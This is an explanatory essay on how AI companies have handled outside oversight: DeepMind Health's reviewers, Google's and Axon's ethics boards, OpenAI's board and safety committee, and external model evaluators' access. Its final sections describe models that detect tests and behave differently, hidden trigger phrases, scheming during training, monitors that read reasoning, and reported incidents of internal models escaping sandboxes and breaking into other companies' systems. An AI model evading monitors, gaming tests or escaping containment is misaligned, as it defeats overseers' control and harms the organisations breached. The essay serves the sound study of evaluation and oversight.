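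The reviewers did not need secret documents to see a problem with the promise on DeepMind's website that health data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". A research project on breast cancer scans was going to use Google's cloud storage. The reviewers thought there was a good reason for this because Google's storage is very secure, but they warned that some people would think DeepMind had already broken its promise. They asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

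Suleyman had assured the panel that DeepMind would remain independent of Google in sharing data. Huppert replied that only a binding, public commitment would make people certain of it, according to BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018). Suleyman was in a weak position to offer one because he and the other founders had failed to win lasting independence for the whole company through Project Mario.

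Five months after the report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google.

If Alphabet was already discussing the move in the first half of 2018, a reviewer who had signed a confidentiality agreement might have learned of it and objected in private, but could not have warned patients or hospitals. The panel's members had signed no such agreement, so they could not have known the details, but they warned everyone about the general danger before it happened. That was probably better for the public, though worse for anyone inside Alphabet who wanted good advice before deciding.

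The panel could have let members speak freely by default while one or two signed a narrow agreement before a particular briefing, on condition that they could tell the public that the briefing had taken place and whether it had changed their view. The panel's use of lawyers was already close to this. Mills & Reeve, which like any law firm owed its client confidentiality, read unredacted documents and gave conclusions that the panel could publish. But a company can gradually move more topics into the confidential briefings, and members who know something they can't repeat may become more careful about everything they say.

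### New rules in 2018

By the end of the first year, the members wanted to change some of the rules. Unpaid work was hard on people whose employers wouldn't donate their time, and a one-year term was too short to understand the subject. The members were also uneasy that Suleyman had simply picked them, and Shah had suggested letting anyone apply.

The panel considered asking a foundation to pay its members, which would have been more independent, but it doubted that a third party would want to save DeepMind money, so it preferred a fee from DeepMind. The panel and DeepMind agreed on £6,157 a year each, the standard pay for a part-time director of a health service trust, with an additional payment for the chair. For nine members this comes to £55,413 before the chair's additional payment, slightly more than the panel's original budget for everything else. Members could give the money to charity.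 They had to sign the pledge and attend at least three of the four yearly meetings, but they still signed no confidentiality agreement.

For its part, DeepMind asked the reviewers to give it at least five working days' notice and a chance to respond before they published anything about what they had learned, apart from the annual report.

The five-day notice period was a mild limit on publication. DeepMind could not remove anything, and five days is enough time to correct an error or prepare a reply. But at least for written statements, it ended the freedom to speak "however and whenever we wish" that the panel had advertised a year earlier. The delay would have mattered most during a fast-moving scandal, when a reviewer's comment is more useful on the first day than several days later.

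Control over appointments was a more serious weakness. The members agreed that the chair and a representative of DeepMind would nominate new reviewers, but that DeepMind's head of applied AI, the executive responsible for the work under review, would make the final decision. This was still an improvement on 2016, when Suleyman had chosen all nine reviewers without any procedure. But the company could have used it to replace critics with friendlier people over a few years, and an outsider would have had trouble noticing.

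There is no sign that DeepMind used the power this way. The three new reviewers it approved in 2018 included a senior barrister, David Lock, and Jeremy Taylor of National Voices, a coalition of patients' charities. They served only a few months before the closure.

### How the panel ended

On November 13, 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King announced the transfer in *Scaling Streams with Google* and promised that hospitals would keep control of their data, but they did not mention the panel. In a Financial Times article published the same day and reposted by the business information association BIIA, a company spokesperson said the panel had overseen DeepMind Health "as a UK entity" and was unlikely to be the right structure now that the unit would be part of a global effort.

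Julia Powles, a legal scholar at New York University who had long criticised the Royal Free deal, said the transfer proved that DeepMind's promises were meaningless without a contract. Huppert, who had stepped down as chair that summer, was calmer and expected the data to remain under the hospitals' strict control.

Huppert gives the reorganisation as the cause of the panel's closure, and the timing fits. DeepMind kept its health research, the applied work went to Google Health, and the unit that the panel had reviewed no longer existed. But the reorganisation doesn't explain why nobody replaced the panel. The Streams team stayed in London under the same leader and kept working with the same hospitals, so Google could have set up a similar panel to review its work. According to Medical Device Network, Google announced no plans to do so or to keep publishing its hospital contracts.

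Disputes about the panel's role may help explain that. Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements* summarises the Wall Street Journal's article of April 15, 2019, which described arguments over whether the panel was effective. The reviewers' complaints about access and authority would have made the panel harder to defend as a success, both to Google and to the reviewers themselves.

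Remarks by Brin in Mallaby's history of DeepMind suggest a less flattering reason for ending the panel, annoyance at its criticism. The timing is consistent with this, because the panel had just published its sharpest comments about Alphabet. But DeepMind Health's leaders did not act as if they wanted to get rid of the panel. They had recently agreed to pay its members and approved three new ones. In June, King (2018) thanked the reviewers in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* and wrote that their challenges "make us better".

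DeepMind's managers may have valued the panel while people at Google resented it, and Google's opinion mattered more after the transfer. Suleyman, who had created the panel and persuaded the lawyers to accept its terms, lost day-to-day control of the health team in late 2018 (Fortune, 2019). Most likely, the reorganisation ended the panel and then nobody with power at Google wanted another. Google had never asked for the panel and had received mainly awkward questions from it.

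Fear of competitors had little to do with the panel's closure. No leak from the panel prompted it, and none of these explanations involves a rival learning something from a reviewer. Commercial secrecy may well have limited what the members could see of DeepMind's research and Alphabet's plans, however.

The panel had planned a final report on the lessons it had learned. The nearest published equivalent is Huppert's short review, which calls the results "a mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved how DeepMind Health worked but failed to show the public that the company was trustworthy. He partly blames journalists, who were used to reports that companies had cleaned up before release and so assumed the panel was hiding a larger fault when it mentioned a small one. Readers might have learned to take the panel's criticisms at face value after several more years, but it had published only two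 reports.

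## Councils and boards that were dissolved, bypassed or left uninformed, 2018 to 2024

In March 2019, four months after DeepMind announced that its health team would move to Google, Google appointed its own outside advisers, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed the eight members, who included a privacy economist, a philosopher, several computer scientists and a former US deputy secretary of state. Google planned four council meetings that year and a published report summarising the discussions.

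### Google's council, which never met

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told a conference that Google's AI council would review the company's projects and plans and report on whether any broke its AI principles. The council would have no set agenda and no veto, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019). Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, complain that nobody knew which projects the council would monitor, to whom it would report or which executives would act on its advice. Google expected the members to work unpaid. The announcement gave them no right to see particular documents.

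*What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), by the AI researcher and council member Joanna Bryson, gives the best account of what the members would have seen. Bryson writes that Google planned to spend the entire first meeting on a draft policy for face recognition, which the members would try to pick apart. The meeting would have taken one day, at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from them each year. Showing outsiders a draft policy is sensible because they can find its weaknesses without learning how Google trains its models. Bryson also wanted to know whether Google had discovered anything new about identifying people. A full answer might have helped a competitor, but the council ended before anyone had to decide whether to give her one.

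Google employees campaigned against one council member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whom critics accused of opposing gay and transgender rights. Another member resigned. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived concerns about Google's military work, according to an Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post. On April 4, nine days after announcing the council, Google updated the announcement to say that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company was ending it.

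The council ended before Google had a chance to withhold anything from it, and fear of competitors played no visible part in that. Gibbens did have a possible commercial conflict of interest. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reports that her company worked in defence and that the council was to discuss whether Google should work on military AI. But the reported objections were to military work itself, not to what her company might gain from hearing Google's plans.

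Google published the members' names, which DeepMind had not done for its safety board. People objected within days, but Google had already made the appointments. Even Bryson had learned late who the other members were. Google could have asked its employees and critics about a provisional list without revealing any secrets.

Bryson defends the choice of members, saying that the council was never meant to control Google and that the company wanted forceful people who thought differently from its own staff. That is a good reason to invite James to criticise a draft policy, but a weaker one for putting her on a council that also had to reassure the public.

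### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 and gave it much clearer rights. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) reproduces the company's commitments. Axon promised to let the board discuss any ethically risky technology it was considering, and to consult the board before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. It also promised to explain the logic of its algorithms, describe their training data, list every input they used and disclose its security measures. Members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings.

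Unlike DeepMind's health reviewers, the members signed a limited confidentiality agreement. It barred them from discussing products that Axon was developing or had abandoned, but they could discuss a product once Axon had made it public. The agreement was one reason some civil rights advocates were reluctant to take part. Those who joined thought it was worth signing because Axon's engineers then answered detailed questions, and they reported that the company had always provided the information they asked for.

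Axon was so anxious to keep its promises that its presentations at early meetings gave ethics board members too much information at once and left little time for discussion. It later sent short videos in advance. The board's advice also led Axon to keep face recognition off its body cameras.

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) reports that the board spent more than a year on the proposal, concentrating on situations where police might otherwise shoot an armed person. The board designed a trial with strict safeguards, including a lock that would prevent the weapon from firing until a supervisor approved, but then voted eight to four against holding it. The majority doubted that police departments would reliably follow the rules.

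Less than three weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced on June 2, 2022, that the company was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had never assessed that use. Axon told the members shortly before the announcement, and they pleaded with the company to wait. Nine of the twelve members resigned four days after the announcement. They included Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, who later co-wrote the proposal for auditing AI companies.

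Smith argued that the drone could save lives and that the public needed to hear about it as part of the debate on school safety, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that the operating principles required Axon to consult the board before going public. His reading fits the text better than a defense Smith could have offered, that he was announcing an idea and the promise to consult before a launch did not yet apply. Axon had separately promised to involve the board when it was *considering* a risky technology.

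There is no sign that Axon kept the board out of the decision for fear of a leak. Board members had known about the drone for over a year, and none of these accounts mentions a leak. Competitors came up mainly in the board's debate about the product, where members considered that Axon might set a high standard for the industry by moving first, or might prompt rivals to sell armed drones without the safeguards.

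The resigning members of Axon's AI Ethics Board wanted competitors to learn from some of their work. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) describes openness about Axon's plans as valuable to other police suppliers, which often had lower ethical standards. An overseer who cares about the whole industry has good reason to want rivals to copy a safeguard, but the company that paid to develop it may prefer to keep it as a selling point.

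If Axon had continued developing the drone without announcing it, the confidentiality agreement might have prevented members who resigned in protest from explaining why. Once Axon announced the drone, they could discuss it, but their January 2023 report used only product details that Axon had already disclosed in places such as press releases and patent filings.

Axon paused the project after the resignations, and the board disbanded. A new advisory council, led by an Axon executive vice president, followed in September 2022. A year later, The Markup found that the old board's reports were gone from Axon's website and that the site had no reports or operating principles from the new council.

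### What an ethics board should be able to find out

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, which Schuett wrote with Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier in 2023, gives no fixed list of what a board should see, because that depends on the board's job. It warns that a company may withhold or misrepresent facts, deliver them late or hide the important ones in long documents. The paper suggests that boards might gather some information themselves, through formal requests for documents and conversations with a few trusted employees, and recommends checking sources against each other. According to the paper, managers' reports are likely to be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative, while internal auditors and outside assurance firms are likely to be the most objective.

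Axon's board had already adopted some of this advice. One member served as an ombudsperson whom employees could approach with concerns. An employee who knew about the school plan could have warned her earlier, but the board could only advise, so it would still have had to persuade Smith.

The paper gives less advice on confidentiality. It suggests that an employee could take a sensitive concern to the ethics board at lower risk than to an outsider, because the board belongs to the company or has a contract with it. It also lists as an advantage that an external board could work for several companies and build up expertise. That board would then know the secrets of several competitors, a problem that METR's codenames and mock interrogations are meant to control.

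### What a director has a right to see

An adviser gets whatever access the company promises, while a member of its board of directors has a legal right to information. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, a director may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role. A company that refuses must prove to a court that the director's purpose is improper. Directors have this broad right because they are responsible for the company and need information to supervise it.

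A conflict of interest can limit a director's right to company information. Directors owe the company loyalty, so they may not pass its secrets to a competitor, and a director who wants technical plans in order to help a rival has an improper purpose. Boards can usually resolve such disputes without a judge. The director can leave the room during a sensitive discussion, or the other directors can openly form a committee that excludes the conflicted member. Managers, however, generally can't decide on their own to withhold information from a director.

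Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law passed in 1914, is stricter. It forbids one person to serve as a director or officer of two competing companies at the same time, and the government does not have to show that the person passed on any secrets. The rule applies only to companies above a certain size and exempts those with small competing sales, which in 2024 meant less than about $4.9 million. If two companies start competing after someone has joined both boards, that person usually has a year to leave one.

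Eric Schmidt, who attended DeepMind's safety board meeting in 2015, had faced this problem at Apple when he was both Google's chief executive and an Apple director. He left the room when Apple's board discussed the iPhone. As Google moved into phones and computer operating systems, he would have had to miss more of each meeting. He left Apple's board in 2009, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the overlap.

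Section 8 would not have kept Musk off DeepMind's safety board, because he was neither a director nor an officer of DeepMind.

### Musk and Hoffman leave OpenAI's board

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Huddleston (2018) reported in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* that, according to OpenAI, Musk's carmaker Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict". The conflict was real, because Tesla had hired the OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2017 to work on self-driving cars while Musk was helping to govern OpenAI. But section 8 almost certainly did not require him to leave, since OpenAI had little or nothing to sell. OpenAI's explanation was also incomplete, because Musk had recently tried and failed to take control of the company.

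OpenAI said Musk would remain an adviser. Advisers can hear a company's plans without owing it a director's legal duties, so his leaving the board would remove the conflict of interest only if OpenAI also stopped sharing sensitive information with him.

Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. One of them, Inflection AI, was building a chatbot, and he had co-founded it in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Hoffman was also a director of Microsoft, which, like OpenAI, sold access to OpenAI's models. Elon Musk later alleged in court that Hoffman's service on both boards had violated section 8 of the Clayton Act, which restricts people from serving as directors of competing companies.

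OpenAI did not treat every possible conflict as a reason for a director to leave. Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board while running Quora, a question-and-answer site whose app Poe offered chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. The different treatment is defensible because Quora, unlike Inflection, was not trying to build a leading AI model, and it was OpenAI's customer as well as a possible rival. But D'Angelo still had a commercial interest in knowing which products OpenAI would launch next.

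### Learning about ChatGPT from Twitter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher then on the company's board, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of the release "on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She must have meant the outside directors, since Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were on the board and also ran much of the company. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening and sometimes lied outright.

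PYMNTS also reports her complaints that Altman had not disclosed his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund and had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

The directors had a right to information about all of this, but the right to inspect records is of little use to a director who doesn't know there is a product to ask about.

ChatGPT is the most famous of Toner's examples but probably the weakest. BNN Bloomberg (2024) notes that the launch was relatively quiet and that OpenAI described the chatbot simply as a model that "interacts in a conversational way". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board a year after the launch, argued in The Economist that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for months. If managers saw it that way, they may not have thought the board needed to know.

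OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to make sure that the company's technology benefited humanity. Giving a free chatbot to the public was a bigger step than offering the same underlying model to programmers, and the company could easily have told the directors by email.

The complaint about safety processes is more serious because directors can ask for information they know is missing, but may see no reason to ask again after receiving a false answer.

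The Atlantic reported that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot, which may explain why OpenAI launched ChatGPT in a hurry. But competition is a poor explanation for not telling the directors about the launch. OpenAI has not said that it withheld the news from them to prevent a leak. Altman would have had a legitimate reason not to brief Hoffman, who was still on the board and had co-founded a chatbot company, but he could have told the other directors while Hoffman was out of the room.

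### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts the five days that followed. The board removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Brockman said only one member of the management team, Mira Murati, had known in advance. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire both men. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated them and resigned. On November 22, Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

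Toner, D'Angelo, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had voted to dismiss Altman. The board had nine members at the start of the year, so a majority required five votes. By November, Hoffman and two other directors had left, and four votes out of six were enough. Hoffman's departure over a conflict of interest had therefore helped make it easier to dismiss Altman.

The directors believed that Altman had kept them uninformed, but they told employees very little and published no examples of what he had concealed. They may have been worried about lawsuits or revealing confidential facts, but their silence made it easy for employees to assume that they had no good reason for firing him. In their letter, the employees accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI.

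Relations with a competitor made the dispute worse. In October Toner had co-written a research paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman complained to colleagues that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Reuters reported that during the five days the board approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies. Amodei declined.

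Investors in an ordinary company would be appalled if its directors dismissed a successful chief executive and then proposed a merger with a competitor he was beating, but OpenAI's directors served a nonprofit with a mission to benefit humanity. Its charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and would help it instead. Anthropic was not clearly ahead in 2023, so the promise did not apply directly, but it shows that the directors could reasonably put the mission before OpenAI's market position. Nobody has produced evidence that any of them gave Anthropic OpenAI's technical secrets.

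Taylor, the new chair, responded to Toner's interview on OpenAI's behalf, saying he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues". He pointed to an independent review, which had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security.

According to OpenAI's summary of the review, the law firm WilmerHale found that the board had lost trust in Altman and had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct did not make dismissal necessary. Those findings don't contradict Toner's main complaint, that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check Toner's examples against the evidence the lawyers collected.

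### Microsoft gives up its seat

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but learned of Sam Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. After Altman returned, Microsoft was given a non-voting observer, who could attend board meetings and read confidential papers. Observers do not normally owe a company the duties of a director, so they can learn its plans with fewer legal limits on using that information.

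This arrangement became harder to defend as Microsoft built up its own AI business. In March 2024 it hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff. It gave up the observer seat in July, saying that OpenAI's new board had made enough progress that the role was unnecessary. Antitrust authorities in the United States and Europe were examining the partnership at the time, and their scrutiny is probably a better explanation. Later that month, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report.

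Section 8 mentions only directors and officers, so it is less clear how far it restricts observers. Observers raise the same practical worry, because they hear the same secrets. Among the changes to OpenAI's board in these years, Microsoft's withdrawal is the most clearly connected with competition, though the pressure probably came from regulators and not from a leak by an overseer.

### The Safety and Security Committee

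In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, resigned and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Less than ten days after dissolving the team, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions across all its projects. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) lists the directors on the committee as Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

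The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and report to the full board. OpenAI would then publish an update on the recommendations it had adopted, as far as safety and security allowed. Readers might therefore never learn which recommendations the board rejected, even though those would be better evidence of the company's priorities than the ones it adopted.

Altman's membership was a more obvious problem. The committee would judge decisions he had made or approved, and employees with complaints about management would take them to a group that included the chief executive. He had also just returned to the full board after former directors accused him of withholding information.

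In September 2024, Altman and Taylor left OpenAI's committee, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. OpenAI said its managers would brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. This gave it far more power than Axon's board or Google's council had. All four members were OpenAI directors, so the committee was independent of management but not of the company.

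Fan and Nguyen would change corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board-level AI safety committee. Directors are well suited to handling secrets because they already owe the company loyalty, and section 8 of the Clayton Act generally keeps directors of its large competitors off the board. The committee would also have a firmer legal right to information than any promise could give an advisory board.

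The committee's members still work part-time and rely heavily on what managers tell them. If a briefing omits a failed test, they won't know to use their power to delay the release unless someone else tells them about the failure. They could reduce that risk by hiring their own technical experts and speaking privately with the researchers who run the tests.

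## Outside testers from 2023, and ways to check a model without taking its secrets away

OpenAI's safety committee hears how a model did in its tests from managers who usually want to release it. Since 2023, AI companies have also let some outsiders run their own tests. These testers have a narrower job than a board. They try to find out what a particular model can do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, rather than advise a company on whether to build something.

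The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, was one of the first outside testers. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-4 before the launch in March 2023, and the center checked whether the model could acquire money, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The testers could send GPT-4 instructions and read the replies, but could not train it further. The team also never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts.

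Most outside tests since then have worked in much the same way. When a model is finished or nearly finished, the company gives the testers an API, a connection through which their software can send questions and collect answers. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the usual form of outside evaluation up to 2026. Some testers have had more than 20 working days with a model before its release, while others have had less than a week or no time.

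An API protects secrets very well because the weights stay on the company's computers. A tester who later joins a competitor brings little more than an impression of how good the model was.

### What OpenAI stopped publishing

In 2020 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time. Seven years earlier he had written to Elon Musk that OpenAI did not need to share its science once it got closer to building AI.

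OpenAI did promise to show a few outsiders of its choosing further details that it kept from the public. They would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

These details matter to testers. For example, if a test's questions were in the training data, the model may have memorized the answers, and a tester who knows nothing about the data can't tell.

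In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. One reason it gave was competitive advantage. A rival could collect the reasoning in bulk and train its own model to imitate it. OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, which required not training the model to make its reasoning look good. It didn't want to show users what the reasoning might contain without that training.

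Neither is a strong reason to hide the text from a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement. But a tester who uses the ordinary API sees only what a customer sees, unless the company makes an exception. Not seeing the text can make harmful behaviour much harder to detect. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR experiment on monitors, programs that watch AI agents for harmful behaviour. Letting the monitors read the agents' reasoning raised the average share of bad behaviour they caught from 52% to 80%.

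### What companies have let testers see since

OpenAI made an exception when METR tested GPT-5 in 2025. METR read the full reasoning behind some of the model's answers and received background information it had asked for, including whether training might have made the reasoning misleading. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

Some testers now also get models without the usual safety training. Testers learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them, and a criminal may find a way around the refusal. METR has tested developers' best internal models, which customers could not yet use.

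Britain's AI Security Institute has seen a similar change. When Google DeepMind let outsiders, apparently including the institute, test Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it left the safety training and filters in place and did not let them train the model further. In 2025 OpenAI gave the institute versions of GPT-5 with fewer guardrails and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and let it read the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and the institute jointly reported in 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model is much better than GPT-5.6 at solving tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what its reasoning shows.

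That makes access to raw reasoning less valuable just as testers are starting to get it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that competition may push developers towards models that do not reason in readable text at all. It also argues that the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, and the American government's testing centre, CAISI, still lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

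The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association, says outside assessors can confirm a company's results, test its claims with independent methods, or supply expertise it lacks. The Forum's members would use assessors "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to involve them.

### The argument for looking inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that questioning a model can reveal faults but can't show that there are none. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it reads one particular five-word phrase, and each word could be any of 10,000. There are 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, possible phrases. At a million questions a second, trying them all would take about three million years.

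The paper uses much the same scale from black-box to white-box access as Hurel and colleagues. Its white-box access includes the activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it works) and the gradients, which show how a small change anywhere would alter the output. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further. The paper adds two more kinds of access:

- *De facto white-box access* lets the auditor run all the same procedures without being able to copy the weights.
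- *Outside-the-box access* covers what surrounds the model: code, documents, training data and the company's own test results. Hurel and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, so the terms are not quite standard.

Gradients make it much faster to find inputs that break a model, because they show which changes will do the most damage. Fine-tuning shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, since a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training. Internal test results let auditors focus on what the company hasn't tried.

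In the paper's best example, an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by changing its answers to please liberals or conservatives. An auditor who can only ask the model questions can collect examples in which it doesn't. One with white-box access can also check whether anything inside the model records which side the user is on. If nothing does, the model can't be adjusting its answers to suit. But Casper and colleagues admit that the tools for reading a model's internals are imperfect, and failing to find something inside a large model may only mean that the auditor used the wrong tool.

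Companies have resisted this kind of access. Google told the European Union in 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. They worry that question-and-answer tests will become the legal norm and give people false reassurance.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on simple questioning because it works on any kind of model, gives results that match how the system behaves in use, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. But the paper treats this as the least an auditor needs and leaves open when more is necessary, so the two positions are closer than they look. An auditor can check whether a loan approval system treats women worse than men by submitting the same application twice with only the sex changed.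 That method won't work on a model that behaves well because it has detected the test.

Casper and colleagues argue that other industries already manage the risk of auditors leaking what they see. They propose three kinds of protection: software that keeps the weights on the company's servers, secure rooms on its premises, and contracts and laws like those that bind financial auditors. They think these could reduce the risk to about the level companies already accept from their own staff.

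They also concede that, without outside laws, a company may find it harder to enforce the rules on auditors than on employees, who have a salary to lose.

### Risks that arise before release

Apollo Research (2026), which specialises in testing for deception, concludes that outside evaluators need white-box access. It gives a newer reason, which is that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. A model that can both deceive and recognise a test could behave well until its release and differently afterwards, and more tests of the same kind would not expose it.

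Even an accurate test result on the finished model comes too late for some dangers. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, METR argued that a company's own use of a model can do serious harm before anyone outside knows about it. An AI agent might sabotage research or copy its weights to computers that the company doesn't control. METR compared this with research on dangerous pathogens, where precautions start in the laboratory, before any product goes on sale.

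This forecast, made in 2025, came true in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its own models had got into other organisations' systems during security tests, and one of Meta's models did something similar. Charnock and colleagues describe all of these as incidents during internal testing, so a check of the final version just before launch could not have prevented them.

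One remedy is to test earlier and more often. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, suggests testing whenever a model outperforms the previous best during training, and again after release when the company adds a tool or a way to customise the model. Progress outside the company can also be a reason to test again, because a new agent program may make an old model more capable.

Apollo Research proposes that outsiders assess the training run, looking for the point where a model starts *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. A developer that says its model didn't start scheming can't easily prove it without revealing how it trains its models. An independent assessor could look at the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion.

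Apollo also argues that companies would lose little by sharing a group of experts to detect scheming, because this work doesn't make one company's product better than another's. The arrangement is worthwhile only if most developers join, since a single company can't give such a group enough work. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it would be an obvious candidate for the job. Its point about shared expertise is still sound, but the same people would see several rivals' training methods.

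The first steps need not reveal much. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo suggests evaluators could begin by writing tests for the developer to run on its own intermediate versions of a model. The developer could also offer those versions through an API, as it does with finished models, and the tests could run while training continues.

### Company laptops and locked rooms

An evaluator who needs to see more can work at the company's office on a company laptop. The company can log every file they open, check whatever they want to take out, and have a lawyer review their notes or an outside party keep the notes. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work a little like this. The bank under inspection has to give them a lockable office and read-only access to its systems.

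In principle, this arrangement hides very little from the evaluator, but it prevents the evaluator from taking files away. To protect a training method that the evaluator can remember, the company relies on the evaluator's discretion and the contract.

The evaluator also has to trust the company, mainly to show the systems it really uses. A company that knows when a visit will happen can tidy up its documents and coach its staff. Nuclear and food inspectors deal with this by arriving unannounced. Charnock and colleagues think surprise visits would be harder at an AI company, which may need time to vet the visitors and prepare their equipment. They also warn that evaluators could become less independent if the company has too much control over their notes. A company that reads the notes each evening knows what the report will criticise long before it sees a draft.

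### Testing from a distance

Remote access can let auditors study a model's internal workings, as well as its answers to questions, without holding a copy of it. In one design that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors get full access to a mock version of the model and its data. They develop tests on the mock version and send them to the company, which runs them on the real model and returns the results.

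But the results can reveal the model's weights. A basic step in a neural network multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce another list, *y* = *Wx*. An auditor who sees both *x* and *y* often enough can find *W* by solving simultaneous equations. If *x* contains 10,000 numbers, 10,000 sufficiently different pairs are enough, apart from rounding errors. The model produces a new pair for each word or part of a word it reads, so one long document might supply them all. Someone therefore has to decide which measurements are safe to release, and Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes when the company objects to a request.

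Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a test loses its value if the developer sees the questions and can train the model on them. The developer can normally see the questions when the test runs on its servers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also look for safeguards that protect both the evaluators and the model.

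Special hardware may help with both problems. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data. Anthropic presents this as a way to protect customers' data and its own weights. An evaluation could use the same technique, combining the weights and the test questions only inside a machine that neither side can look into. Both sides would have to trust the hardware's maker and whoever checked the software running on it.

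### Asking the company

An evaluator can also send the company written questions and follow up where an answer is vague or worrying. If the questions go from general to specific, the company reveals only as much as each stage requires. The company can answer "Did you train the model to make its reasoning look good?" with one word, but checking that answer independently could mean reading the training code.

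METR tried this on a larger scale for its *Frontier Risk Report* in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI filled in a detailed questionnaire about what their models could do, how they used AI internally and how they monitored it. According to Charnock and colleagues, the answers contained information not in any public document. METR could also compare the companies, and found that some tracked their internal use of computing power much better than others. None of the four required METR to get its approval before publishing, but the report omits some context without marking each omission.

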